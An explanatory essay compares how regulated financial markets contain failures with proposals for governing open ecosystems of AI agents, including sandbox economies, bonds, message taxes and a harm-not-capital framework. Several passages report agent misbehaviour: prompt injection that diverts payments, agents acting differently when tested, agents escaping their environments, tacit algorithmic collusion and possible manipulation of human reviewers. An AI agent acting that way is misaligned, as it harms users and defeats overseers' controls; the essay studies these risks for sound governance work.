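# Where finance misleads as a model for deploying many AI agents

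## How regulated markets contain failures, and what an open agent ecosystem is

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by taking actions, such as calling software, sending messages or making payments. Companies and private users now run many of them, and some have begun to deal with one another. An agent planning a trip, for example, can ask a hotel's agent for a price. Researchers who study what may go wrong when many agents interact often use financial markets as their model, because trading programs have long interacted at high speed and have occasionally failed together. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably helped send US share prices into a sudden dive, as a warning for any economy of AI agents.

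Finance also offers remedies. Exchanges halt trading, brokers limit what customers can buy, clearinghouses collect deposits to cover losses, and central banks lend during panics. Each remedy depends on conditions that regulated markets meet so routinely that few participants have to think about them. Following a single order through the system, and then supposing the buyer goes broke, shows what those conditions are.

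### The path of an order

A futures contract commits its holder to buy or sell something, such as crude oil, at a fixed price on a later date. On the US exchanges that CME Group owns, a clearing member, typically a broker or a bank, must take financial responsibility for every trade, according to *CME Clearing Risk Management and Financial Safeguards*, a CME Group document whose figures date from about 2017. To be a clearing member, a broker that clears only exchange-traded futures and options must hold at least $5 million in capital, pay at least $500,000 into a common guaranty fund, and let CME inspect its books and risk controls.

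The order must first pass an access check, an automatic test applied before an order or action takes effect. CME requires clearing members to set credit limits for their customers and gives them software that applies limits before a trade happens. When an account breaches its limit, the software can warn the broker, block any order that would add to the risk, or cancel orders that are still waiting. The exchange also screens out orders at clearly erroneous prices. These checks depend on customers having no other way to reach sellers; otherwise, the credit limits would bind only careful customers. The broker's desk and the exchange's order system are both control points, places that activity must pass through and where someone can refuse, slow or stop it.

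She may also run into a position limit, a cap on how much of one thing a single participant may hold or do across all its accounts. Counting across accounts is hard because a trader who wants to corner the oil market can open accounts with five brokers, none of whom sees the other four accounts. CME's market regulation staff receive position data on large accounts and can add up one owner's holdings across several clearing members. Brokers also report large positions to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures markets. A position limit therefore works only if someone can tell that the five accounts belong to one person.

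If the order passes, the exchange matches it with a seller's. Two emergency controls are available at this stage. A circuit breaker pauses or slows activity for everyone when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. One of CME's suspends matching for some seconds after a large price move within a short set period, while others can halt trading for the rest of the day. A circuit breaker requires a number that everyone accepts as a sign of trouble, which in a market is the price, and a place where trading can be stopped for everyone at once. A kill switch stops one participant or one class of participants. A clearing member can use CME's to block all new orders from a trading firm and cancel its waiting ones in a single step, but the firm keeps the positions it already holds. The switch works only because every order carries an identifier and has to go through the exchange.

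After the match, the two traders no longer depend on each other. A clearinghouse, in this case CME's own clearing division, becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so it carries the risk that one of them defaults. It requires margin, which is money or securities posted in advance to cover a participant's possible losses (CME calls this a "performance bond"). For futures, CME aims to set margin high enough to cover at least 99 percent of potential price moves over one day. Twice a day, it also revalues every futures position at the current price and moves money from the losing side to the winning side, so that unpaid losses don't build up.

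Suppose the minimum margin for the customer's position is $10,000. Because she is a speculator, she posts 10 percent more at the start, or $11,000. The oil price falls and her position loses $1,500. That money goes through the clearinghouse to holders on the other side, leaving $9,500 in her account. This is below the minimum, so her broker must collect another $1,500 to bring her back up to $11,000. This kind of margin works only if everyone accepts the same price for the contract, which they do twice a day. Each gain or loss is calculated from the change in that price.

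### The path of a default

If the fall is much larger and the customer fails to pay, her broker acts first. It has guaranteed her trades, so it pays the clearinghouse out of its own money, closes her position and pursues her for the difference. If the broker can afford this, the default spreads no further, and the seller, who has been dealing with the clearinghouse all along, may never hear of it.

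If the loss also causes the broker to fail, the clearinghouse declares it in default. It tries to move the broker's solvent customers, with their positions and collateral, to a healthy clearing member, and takes over or sells what remains. It then covers the shortfall in a fixed order, which CME Group's *CME Clearing Financial Safeguards Waterfalls* sets out. Suppose the shortfall is $900 million. The broker's own margin covers $600 million, and its guaranty fund contribution covers another $50 million. CME pays the next $100 million, the full amount it puts up for futures. The last $150 million comes from the guaranty fund contributions of other brokers that did nothing wrong.

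CME sizes the fund to cover the simultaneous default of the two members with the largest potential shortfalls in its stress tests. If the fund runs out, CME can bill the surviving members for more, up to 2.75 times their required contributions after a single default. According to CME Group, no past default has exceeded the defaulter's own resources. That is a good record, but it provides little evidence of how the outer layers would perform.

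Sharing losses in this way requires a common unit of loss. A wheat broker's contribution can pay for an oil broker's default because both are measured in dollars.

A clearinghouse can also run short of cash even when it has enough assets. It owes the winning side money today, but much of the collateral it holds is securities that take time to sell. At the end of 2017, CME had a $7 billion credit line from a group of banks to cover this gap, expandable to $10 billion. But banks can run short too, and in a panic they tend to do so together. A central bank then acts as the lender of last resort, lending to institutions that are sound but short of cash. In the United States, the Federal Reserve can lend to banks against collateral, and since 2010 the law has also let it lend, in unusual or exigent circumstances, to clearinghouses that regulators have designated as systemically important. This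 safeguard requires an authority that can create money, because any other lender may be out of funds when everyone wants them.

This picture fits exchange-traded markets best, but much of finance has no central exchange. Banks and dealers trade foreign exchange directly with one another or over many separate platforms, and they negotiate a large share of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) in private. Before the reforms that governments agreed in 2009, many of those private contracts had no clearinghouse either. Without a clearinghouse, each side bears the risk that the other fails. Parts of finance are therefore ungated too, so "finance" as a model for AI agents can mean different things depending on which part is meant.

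### Agents without an exchange

The trading programs in the flash crash operated within the arrangement just described. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a trading algorithm usually belongs to one institution and deals with its counterparties through brokers, exchanges or clearing members. AI agents can do business without an intermediary.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the least governance that any two of their agents share. In some deployments, a single company owns every agent and can impose whatever rules it likes. In others, several companies put their agents into a shared environment under rules they have all signed. An open agent ecosystem consists of AI agents with many different owners that meet over the internet, with no single operator that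 admits them or sets their rules.

Such agents do share protocols, which are agreed formats for messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2025) is a standard that lets applications built on language models reach outside tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets agents find out what other agents can do, hand them tasks and receive the results. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the systems it serves as "independent, potentially opaque". Opaque here means that the hiring agent does not get the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the hiring agent gets a card stating who the other agent is, what it can do and how to reach it, then a task number and updates on the task's state.

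Neither protocol establishes whether an agent should deal with the one at the other end. In *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, a proposal for a shared registry of agents, Xu (2026) writes that before two agents start work, the one relying on the other has no standard way to check who accepted the other's registration, whether the record is current, or whether the directory that listed it had any authority to do so.

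*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses a financial report on a company to show how agents pool their skills. One agent takes the request and divides it up. A second searches for news and corporate filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, a fourth analyses the trend, and the first writes the summary. We can extend the example by giving each agent a different owner and having the user also supply a list of her own investments, so that the report can cover how the company would fit among them.

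Her agent starts by looking for help in a directory. The Almanac, the directory of a platform called Agentverse, listed over 36,000 agents in early 2026. Any developer can add one without approval, which *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) counts among the platform's strengths. ClawHub, a marketplace of add-on skills for the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, requires publishers to have an account on the code-hosting site GitHub that is more than a week old, according to *Governance by Design* (2026). This is easier to meet than a requirement of $5 million in capital. Agents in the Almanac have cryptographic keys that prove which agent performed an action, but not whether two agents have different owners. Forty agents that recommend one another may therefore be Sybil identities, accounts that look independent but belong to one actor. The position limit depended on knowing who each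 participant was, and that knowledge is missing from this first step.

Her agent then hires other agents. Its owner can cap its spending, which is an access check, but only on that one agent. No one has the role that the broker and the exchange had, with the ability to add up everything the filings agent has promised its customers and refuse the next order. *Agent-OSI* (2026), a design for decentralised agent networks, describes the change as a move from "trust the platform" to "verify the counterparty". Each agent must do that verification itself, each time.

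Her agent can then pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency, using x402, a protocol for paying over the web. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversible payments and accounts that require no registration or identification among the characteristic features of cryptocurrencies. Both features are convenient for software but make it harder to get money back. Card networks offer more supervision. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 according to Reid and colleagues, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made the purchase. With either payment method, the service being bought has no common price. Oil contracts are interchangeable, but an analysis of one company for one investor has no market value that anyone could look up twice a day, so there is nothing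 from which to calculate margin.

The analysis agent is short of capacity, so it now passes part of the job, along with the list of investments, to a fifth agent. Under A2A, the user's agent does not have to be told. No supervisor has a record of the whole chain, and the participants cannot easily assemble one. Chiodo and Müller (2025) observe in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* that there is no comprehensive register of deployed AI systems or other algorithms, so even people who try to find out what else is operating around their own system may fail.

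Then the filings agent misreads a table, and the fifth agent leaks the list. An exchange can pause trading in a contract, but no one can pause every agent that relied on the fifth. Each owner can only switch off their own agent. No one knows how many other agents are about to make the same mistake, either. Agents that run on the same model have a common exposure, meaning a shared weakness that makes them fail together. Reid and colleagues note that in an open environment, no deployer can observe how many agents rely on the same model.

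No clearinghouse takes the failed agent's place and delivers the report, and no guaranty fund pays the user. The nearest substitute in current proposals is a bond (or stake), which is a deposit of assets that an agent's owner forfeits if someone finds that the agent misbehaved. A bond requires a judge whose verdict is binding, and an open ecosystem does not come with one. The user can still go to the ordinary courts if she can discover whom to sue, but even a large payment would help her only with the wrong figures. The leak of her list of investments to a stranger is an irreversible harm, one that no later payment or repair can undo. A financial panic is different because a central bank can create as many dollars as it requires.

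Much of this task still lies ahead. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, they found agents working mostly on internal tasks whose output staff or software could check, or in narrow customer-facing roles with strict limits. Companies seldom connected agents to one another on purpose. Private users, who have no compliance department to ask, have moved faster. Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in late January 2026, registered more than 770,000 of them in about a week, although *Governance by Design* cites an analysis that found only about 90,700 active over three weeks. Meta bought Moltbook in March, so at least this meeting place for agents now has an operator.

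Researchers draw three different conclusions from the missing institutions. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose building them, as a governed market where agents have verified owners, post bonds and stop when a circuit breaker trips. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that no financial buffer can absorb the worst harm agents may do, because that harm can't be measured in a common unit or reversed. They conclude that designers must make the catastrophic action impossible in advance. Others look for safeguards that run without a central operator. Gong expects the earliest trials in decentralised finance (DeFi), where programs on a blockchain run trading and lending, because software can already hold an account and make payments there without permission from a bank or exchange.

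## The case for giving AI agents a governed market

After the flash crash of 2010, US regulators let trading programs keep operating and added rules that pause trading when prices move too far. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the blogger meelod concludes from this that AI may not need a literal circuit breaker, but that fast automated systems do need working controls before they fail. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further, arguing that if agents lack a market with rules, someone should build one and bring the agents into it. Their *Virtual Agent Economies* described such markets in September 2025, and *Distributional AGI Safety* turned the idea into a safety proposal three months later.

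### The sandbox economy

In computing, a sandbox is an enclosure where a program can run without affecting anything outside. Tomašev and colleagues use "sandbox economy" for any set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, even if the markets aren't sealed off from the human economy. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if someone designed it, and emergent if it arose as a by-product of people adopting agents. It is permeable to the extent that it and the human economy can affect each other.

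If an agent economy emerges unplanned and nothing separates it from the human economy, agents take part in ordinary commerce, like the agent that hired strangers to write a report on a company. A simulation on a single laboratory server is deliberately designed and sealed off from that commerce. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is drifting towards the first kind of economy, and they want people to design one with a partial barrier before the unplanned one becomes hard to change.

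The barrier is meant to keep a crash among agents from spreading to the rest of the economy. One way to build it is to give agents their own currency, which owners could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. If a bidding war among agents made that currency worthless, people would lose what they had put into it, but not the money in their bank accounts. This protection shrinks as the agent economy grows. Tomašev and colleagues note that insulation depends on how much of all economic activity passes through the sandbox, and if most of it does, little is left outside to protect.

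No single actor can set the level of permeability. Each owner decides whether to connect an agent to a bank account or to another company's agent, and an owner who decides against it loses business but barely changes the overall level. The paper describes this as a collective action problem and acknowledges that it makes deliberate design a significant challenge.

### The four layers

*Distributional AGI Safety* adds a reason for urgency. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means one system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call such a network a patchwork AGI. Testing each agent separately could miss it, so they propose four layers of safeguards that cover the network as well as its members.

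Market design covers the barrier, charges for harmful conduct, a tamper-proof record of what agents do, verified owners, tiered halts and bonds. Baseline agent safety is the entry standard. Each agent must resist manipulation, stop when an authorised overseer tells it to, and run inside its own enclosure. Monitoring and oversight adds people and software that watch the market as it runs. Among other things, they look for clusters of agents that have begun to solve problems no member could solve alone. Regulation adds liability law, common standards, insurance and limits on how much power one group of agents can gather.

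The proposal assumes that any single layer may fail but that the layers together will hold, provided that they fail for largely unrelated reasons. If each of four layers misses one attack in ten and the misses are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets through all four, compared with one in ten if the misses share a single cause. Several of the layers use AI, since AI overseers watch the market and AI judges decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract. If the overseers, judges and traders all run on the same model, a flaw in that model could affect all of them. The paper gives no evidence that the layers' failures would be largely unrelated.

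Insulation is the most demanding part of the market layer. Agents would have no direct access to the open internet, financial systems or critical infrastructure. They would get outside data through vetted gateways, and people would check their code, payments and messages before any of these affected the outside world. In practice, the proposal is for a "permeable sandbox", where every channel in or out is listed, monitored and controlled. Inside such a market, the agent that leaked the user's list of investments might still have received the list, but it would have had no unlisted channel for sending it to a stranger. Insulation is the strongest feature of the proposal because it could prevent an irreversible harm.

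### Rewards, charges and taxes

The other market rules work through prices. Most agents earn their fee by finishing the job, and a faster agent earns more. Tomašev and colleagues would make part of the reward depend on how the agent did the work, for example on whether it followed a written set of principles or passed checks on its intermediate steps. They also want rewards to go beyond a single interchangeable currency. They don't spell out why, but if every reward and penalty is in money, an agent can profit from a breach that earns more than the penalty. It can't use that profit to buy back a safety rating that it can earn only through good conduct.

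Some actions harm everyone except the agent that takes them. Economists' standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the cost that an action imposes on others. One proposal applies this idea to a shared database that agents search before answering questions. An agent that fills the database with near-copies of existing entries makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. Agents would therefore pay a fee when they write an entry, and software would calculate the fee from how closely the new text resembles existing entries. An agent whose contribution is 95 percent redundant would pay a high fee, while one that adds new, verifiable information would pay little.

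Some invented figures show how the fee would work. Suppose each redundant entry costs the other users two cents over its lifetime. An agent wants to add 10,000 automatic summaries, which are worth half a cent each to its owner, or $50 in all. If 95 percent are redundant, they cost the other users $190. Without a fee, the agent adds them anyway, because its owner gains $50 and bears none of that cost. With a fee of $190, it doesn't add them. If only 5 percent were redundant, the fee would be $10 and the agent would go ahead.

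The two-cent figure is hard to set because the harm from a duplicate summary, unlike oil, has no market price, so someone has to estimate it. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of uselessness. If one agent misreads a table in a company filing, a second agent's independent reading of it will look about 95 percent redundant, yet may be the only thing that reveals the mistake. Tomašev and colleagues concede that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that a general version would need separate estimates of the value of information for each kind of problem. The fee therefore suits a narrow market, where the operator knows what the database is for, better than a general one.

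The proposed tax on transactions is cruder than a position limit, but it works even if nobody knows who owns which agent. Because a message costs an agent almost nothing, it can haggle by brute force, query a service thousands of times a minute or probe other agents for weaknesses. The economist James Tobin proposed a small tax on financial transactions to discourage rapid speculation, and the paper proposes adapting the idea to exchanges between agents. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that books a trip in 30 messages pays three cents, while one that sends a million pays $1,000. Splitting the million messages among forty false identities doesn't reduce the total. However, every message has to pass through a gate, and the tax falls on useful messages too, so an agent that asks ten sellers for a quote pays more than one that takes the first offer. The paper states only that such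 taxes have risks and downsides.

### Governing interactions instead of minds

These mechanisms rest on an argument by Tomašev and colleagues that a multi-agent system may be easier to govern than one powerful AI, because the rules apply to visible transactions and do not require understanding how the agents reason. A single very capable model plans internally, and researchers cannot yet read those plans reliably. Agents that divide up a task have to pass work around in messages, which an operator can record, delay or refuse.

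They give the example of a market split into compartments, where an agent that runs code could not directly call an agent with access to private data. It would have to send the request through a slow, monitored gateway. Banks use the same principle when they stop any one employee from both approving and sending a large payment. The bank doesn't have to be certain that either employee is honest, because a theft would need both of them and their cooperation would leave a trace.

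The strength of this argument depends partly on how much one agent can do alone. An agent that can write the code, find the data and analyse it doesn't need to send the messages that the operator would inspect. The paper's answer is that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so cheaper specialists will keep much of the work. That is plausible for routine jobs, but an owner with a dangerous purpose may pay for the stronger model.

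Agents can also coordinate without any sign of it in their messages. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by reacting to the market, without communicating, so a complete record of their messages would show no agreement. The market makes safety depend less on correctly interpreting any single agent, but the proposal still requires each agent to be aligned before it enters, which is the hardest part of the older problem of making a single agent safe.

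### What happens in built markets

Microsoft researchers have tested how well agents trade in a market that someone else designed. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents for customers and agents for businesses met on one central server, where they could search, send messages, propose orders, pay and collect replies. The larger version had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, in a market for either restaurants or contractors. The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's gain, which is the value of having the need met minus the price. They set that value at twice the average price of the items, or at zero if anything the customer required was missing. If a customer wants live music and a dish with an average price of $11, paying $10 at a restaurant that offers both gives a gain of $12, while paying $8 at one without music gives a loss of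 $8.

When the server gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain for customers. The agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and page through lists, but the commercial models still beat simply buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 also cut customers' total gain, by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

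Response speed mattered more than anything a business offered. Every model favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time, so businesses in such a market would do better to buy faster servers than to improve their food. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although it was 4.5 times in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 hired contractors and chose first proposals 60 percent of the time and third proposals 13.3 percent of the time.

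A market operator could correct this with a rule that holds all proposals for a minute and then releases them together. Stock markets use a similar remedy, the batch auction, which removes the advantage of being a fraction of a second faster. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed with each new technology, lists slower price discovery as a drawback of batching. It also notes that current protocols for commerce between agents lack a layer for deciding who gets a scarce good. That gap and the benefit of batching both favour a designed market. A user could tell her own agent to wait for three offers without any operator, but the operator's rule would also cover users who don't think to do this.

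Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat in their descriptions with fake awards, fake reviews and text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and the disguised instructions often diverted all their payments to the cheating business. These models are now far behind the best available, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents. The market was also static, and the agents in it did not learn from bad purchases.

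Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade real possessions. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then traded for them on the office messaging system, each with a $100 budget, and no human approved the deals. In the one run whose deals were binding, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees later handed over the goods, including a snowboard identical to one its recipient already owned.

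The company also ran three parallel versions. In two of them, each participant had a 50 percent chance of getting the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

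In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same starting sum in the agents' currency, so that wealthier users can't outbid everyone else. They recognise that a more capable agent may still bid better. In Anthropic's market, everyone started with $100 and people with the weaker agent still did worse, so an equal start would not be enough to make a governed market fair.

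*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that rules can change agents' conduct. In its experiments, GPT-4o agents sold goods to other GPT-4o agents, which could see the quality only after buying. In one version, the only check on sellers was customer ratings. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit they would lose to the buyer if a challenge showed that they had lied. With ratings alone, sellers passed off poor goods as good ones. Enforceable warrants reduced this deception and raised welfare, and they still helped when the experimenters sent sellers messages that put them under financial pressure.

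In the model behind the experiment, a seller who advertises high quality gets the same price whether or not the claim is true, so lying saves the difference in production cost. If a good item costs $6 to make and a bad one $2, lying saves $4. If buyers always challenge false claims, a lying seller loses a $5 deposit, which makes lying unprofitable. If they challenge only half the time, the expected penalty is $2.50 and lying is profitable again. In general, the deposit multiplied by the chance of a successful challenge has to exceed the saving. This is easy to arrange in the simulation, where every buyer learns the true quality after purchase and the platform settles each challenge correctly, but someone who buys an analysis of a company may not find out for years whether it was any good.

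All these incentives depend on agents responding to gains and losses roughly as people do, and the evidence for this is mixed. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices and trade when their prices meet. Human traders in laboratory versions tend to approach the price at which supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model agents approached it less well than human markets, with large differences between model families. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used language-model agents to repeat an earlier human experiment in which experts know better than their customers what the customers need. The customer agents kept going back to the experts even when staying out of the market would have earned them more on average. This matters because markets discipline bad sellers partly through customers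 leaving.

So built markets can work, and their rules matter a great deal. But these experiments did not test any of the proposal's distinctive parts, which are a barrier against the outside economy, a fee for burdening others and a tax on messages. The case for those still rests on argument and on the comparison with finance.

### Cost, human approval and leakage

Safety checks take time and computing power. If a checked agent costs 12 cents per task and an unchecked one costs 10, and customers can't tell them apart, the unchecked agent gets the business. Tomašev and colleagues raise this objection and propose a safety certificate that customers would pay extra for, although they admit that the costs and risks of complex tasks can't always be estimated in advance. The warrants in Lei and colleagues' market worked by making honest claims cheaper to back than false ones, which gives this proposal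 some support. But fake awards fooled some of the weaker agents in the Microsoft market, so customers' agents would have to verify a certificate with its issuer and ignore what the seller writes about it.

Certificates help customers choose among agents inside the market but don't affect owners who stay outside it, which is where the comparison with finance is weakest. A trader who wants a particular exchange's oil contract has to accept that exchange's rules, because the exchange created the contract, but an agent that reads company filings can sell the same service anywhere. Tomašev and colleagues hope that better records and easier coordination will attract users, and they mention that governments could outlaw dealings with unregistered agents. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton (2025) suggests using payment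 systems as practical and reversible chokepoints. That might reach agents that need ordinary money, but agents that trade favours or pay in cryptocurrency would be harder to reach. The owners who most need supervision have the least reason to accept it, and this remains a valid objection to a governed market unless the law or a payment network compels them to join.

If a market produces a million consequential actions a day and a person takes 30 seconds to approve each one, it needs more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. *Virtual Agent Economies* therefore proposes tiers of oversight. Automated overseers enforce simple rules and flag anomalies, a second tier of automated systems can freeze an account or transaction while gathering evidence, and people review only new, complicated or high-stakes cases. If one action in 1,000 reaches a person, a single reviewer can almost keep up, but safety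 then depends on the software choosing the right thousand cases. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet fully understand how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones, and that a capable system might manipulate the human reviewers.

*Project Deal* suggests another limit on human approval. When Anthropic asked participants to rate individual deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by the stronger model averaged 4.05 and deals by the weaker one 4.06. People who lost money through a weaker agent would probably have approved each deal. The disadvantage appeared only when the researchers compared prices across many transactions, which a market operator can do but an individual user cannot. On this point, the evidence favours a governed market over simply keeping a person in charge of every agent.

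Leakage is a harder objection to answer, and the paper accepts both halves of it. A fully sealed sandbox "would be useless", it says, because agents have to deal with people and businesses outside, and every channel they use to do so could also let harm out. The paper also accepts that strict containment of an individual agent may not be fully achievable, and in tests during 2026 some agents did act outside the environment set for them. It suggests starting with small pilot markets that manage a university campus's electricity, a city's delivery vehicles or the water supply of a farming district, and opening them further to the outside only as evidence accumulates.

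This reply works well for markets like these. A campus electricity market affects the world through known switches and meters, and an engineer can set a safe limit on each. A personal assistant affects the world mainly by sending text to strangers. Its gateway would have to detect the one paragraph among thousands that reveals a client's investments, perhaps in paraphrase, and block it. Starting small does not solve that problem, because a pilot with a few switches provides little practice at screening text.

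## The case that harm by agents cannot be managed like financial loss

A governed market controls agents largely through money. Owners pay a fee when their agents burden others and lose a bond when their agents misbehave. This works only if the harm is equivalent to some sum of money. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, argue that no sum is equivalent to the worst harm. They keep most of the methods banks use to manage the risk of relying on models, but they reject holding capital against losses, which protects a bank when the other methods fail.

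### What capital does for a bank

A bank estimates the expected loss on a loan by multiplying three numbers:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Suppose a borrower owes a bank $1 million and has a 2 percent chance of defaulting within a year. If the borrower defaults, the bank will recover 60 percent of the debt. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × $1 million, or $8,000. The bank can cover that by charging a little more interest.

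Banks hold capital for years when losses run far above the expected figure, as when many borrowers default together in a recession. Capital is the owners' money, which the bank doesn't have to pay back, so it can absorb the excess losses. Under the international rules agreed in Basel, a bank's capital for credit losses should be enough in all but the worst year in a thousand.

This depends on an axiom so natural that bankers rarely state it:

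ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

Here X is the bank's uncertain gains and losses, ρ(X) is the capital it must hold against them, and m is the cash added. Adding $1 million in cash lowers the requirement by exactly $1 million, whatever the source of the risk. A bank can therefore add up its possible losses from mortgages, fraud and trading, and hold one reserve against the total.

### The same sum for an agent

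Nagaraj and Lee propose a counterpart for agents:

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × reach

The probability depends on h, the chance that any one step is harmful, and on T, the number of steps the agent takes before someone checks its work. The chance that a single step goes well is 1 − h, so the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is 0.001, the probability that a run goes wrong is about 9.5 percent over 100 steps and 18.1 percent over 200. Nagaraj and Lee describe this growth as faster than proportional, but their formula makes it slightly slower, because some runs that go wrong in the second hundred steps had already gone wrong in the first. An owner who checks half as often still takes on almost twice the risk.

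Severity replaces loss given default and equals the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody repairs. If an owner notices 80 percent of mistakes in time and can repair half of those, 40 percent of the harm is recoverable and 60 percent remains. Reach, which the paper calls "blast radius", replaces exposure and is the number of records, accounts or systems an action can affect. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps between checks, with a 0.095 probability of a harmful action in that time, and such an action corrupts all 1,000 customer records it can reach. The expected harm is 0.095 × 0.6 × 1,000, or about 57 records. Converting that to dollars would take a separate calculation.

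The formula is easy to misuse by multiplying the average of each factor, because an attack makes all three factors worse at once. Someone who takes control of an agent makes it act harmfully, hides the evidence and uses permissions that the agent never needed in ordinary work. Bankers call this kind of adverse correlation wrong-way risk. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of 12-step sessions, an attack raised the chance of financial harm at each step from 0.4 to 18 percent, cut the recoverable share from 85 to 25 percent and multiplied the reach by 2.5. By the formula, these changes raise the probability of a harmful action during a session from about 5 to 91 percent and the expected harm about 240-fold. Only 3 percent of the simulated sessions came under attack, but they made up 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions. Multiplying the three averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session,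 less than half the true $1,775.

### Three breaks with banking

The formula carries over from banking with some care. Nagaraj and Lee then describe three places where they think the comparison breaks.

Unlike a bank's models, which produce estimates, agents take actions. A loan officer has time to question a credit model's estimate before any money moves, but an agent with access to the account sends the payment itself. The size of an agent's error therefore matters less than how widely its effects spread and whether anyone can reverse the action.

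Extreme losses come mainly from adversaries who adapt. Someone who hides instructions to an agent in a web page (prompt injection) can reword them whenever a filter blocks the old version, whereas a recession does not adapt to a bank's defences. Last year's frequency of successful attacks is therefore a poor predictor of next year's. Agents may also behave differently when they detect a test, which makes a good test result less reassuring. Nagaraj and Lee respond by planning for a range of attacks, weighting each by its cost to the attacker. In their simulation, moderate stress on every weakness at once breached all the limits the owner had set, while no single stress breached them all.

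Capital has no counterpart in managing harm by agents, for three reasons. First, harm lacks a common unit. A single session can leak passwords, pay the wrong person and break a compliance rule, and there is no accepted way to combine these into one total. Second, protections aren't interchangeable. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss wherever it arises, but an hour of a reviewer's time can't replace a database backup. Third, protections have diminishing returns. In the simulation, one more unit of review reduced a measure of large losses by $4,056 when there was almost no review, and by $589 when there was already plenty.

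The remaining reason, which Nagaraj and Lee think is the only one without a fix, is that some harm is irreversible. A reserve cannot undo the theft of a dataset, for example. They conclude that an owner has to make actions that would cause such harm impossible beforehand.

Their comparison of banking practice with its counterpart for agents comes to this, in shortened form:

| Banking practice | Counterpart for agents | Does it carry over? |
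|---|---|---|
| Separate teams that build, check and audit models | The same teams for agents | Yes |
| Inventory of models | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes |
| Independent challenge to each model | Testers who attack the agent | Partly, because real attackers adapt |
| Continuous monitoring | Activity logs, with a new check whenever the underlying model changes | Partly, because agents may notice tests |
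| Expected loss | Expected harm | In structure, but the factors rise together |
| Working backwards from ruin to what could cause it | The same, starting from a catastrophic action | Yes, and it matters more |
| Diversification | Running many agents | No, if they share a model |
| Capital | Review, rollback, limits and prevention | No |
| A dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss | None | No |

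Banks can therefore apply their organisational habits to agents, but they can't rely on the financial buffer. They will have to work out the details without much official help. The paper builds on US guidance from 2011, which the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced in April. According to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the new text excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

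### Judging an agent without a profit figure

The lack of a common unit also makes it harder to tell when an agent is doing badly. A bank can supervise a trader without understanding the trader's strategy. Every evening the risk manager sees how much the desk has made or lost, and if it loses more than, say, $2 million in a month, the bank closes its positions. The same rule works for oil and government bonds, and the bank can add the results together.

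Most agents have goals stated in words, such as "write a report on this company and how it would fit my investments". When an agent misreads a table, no number drops the way an account balance does after a financial loss. An owner can count finished tasks, complaints or passed software tests, but can't combine a passed test and an avoided complaint into a single measure. A threshold that makes sense for a coding agent also can't be applied to one that books trips.

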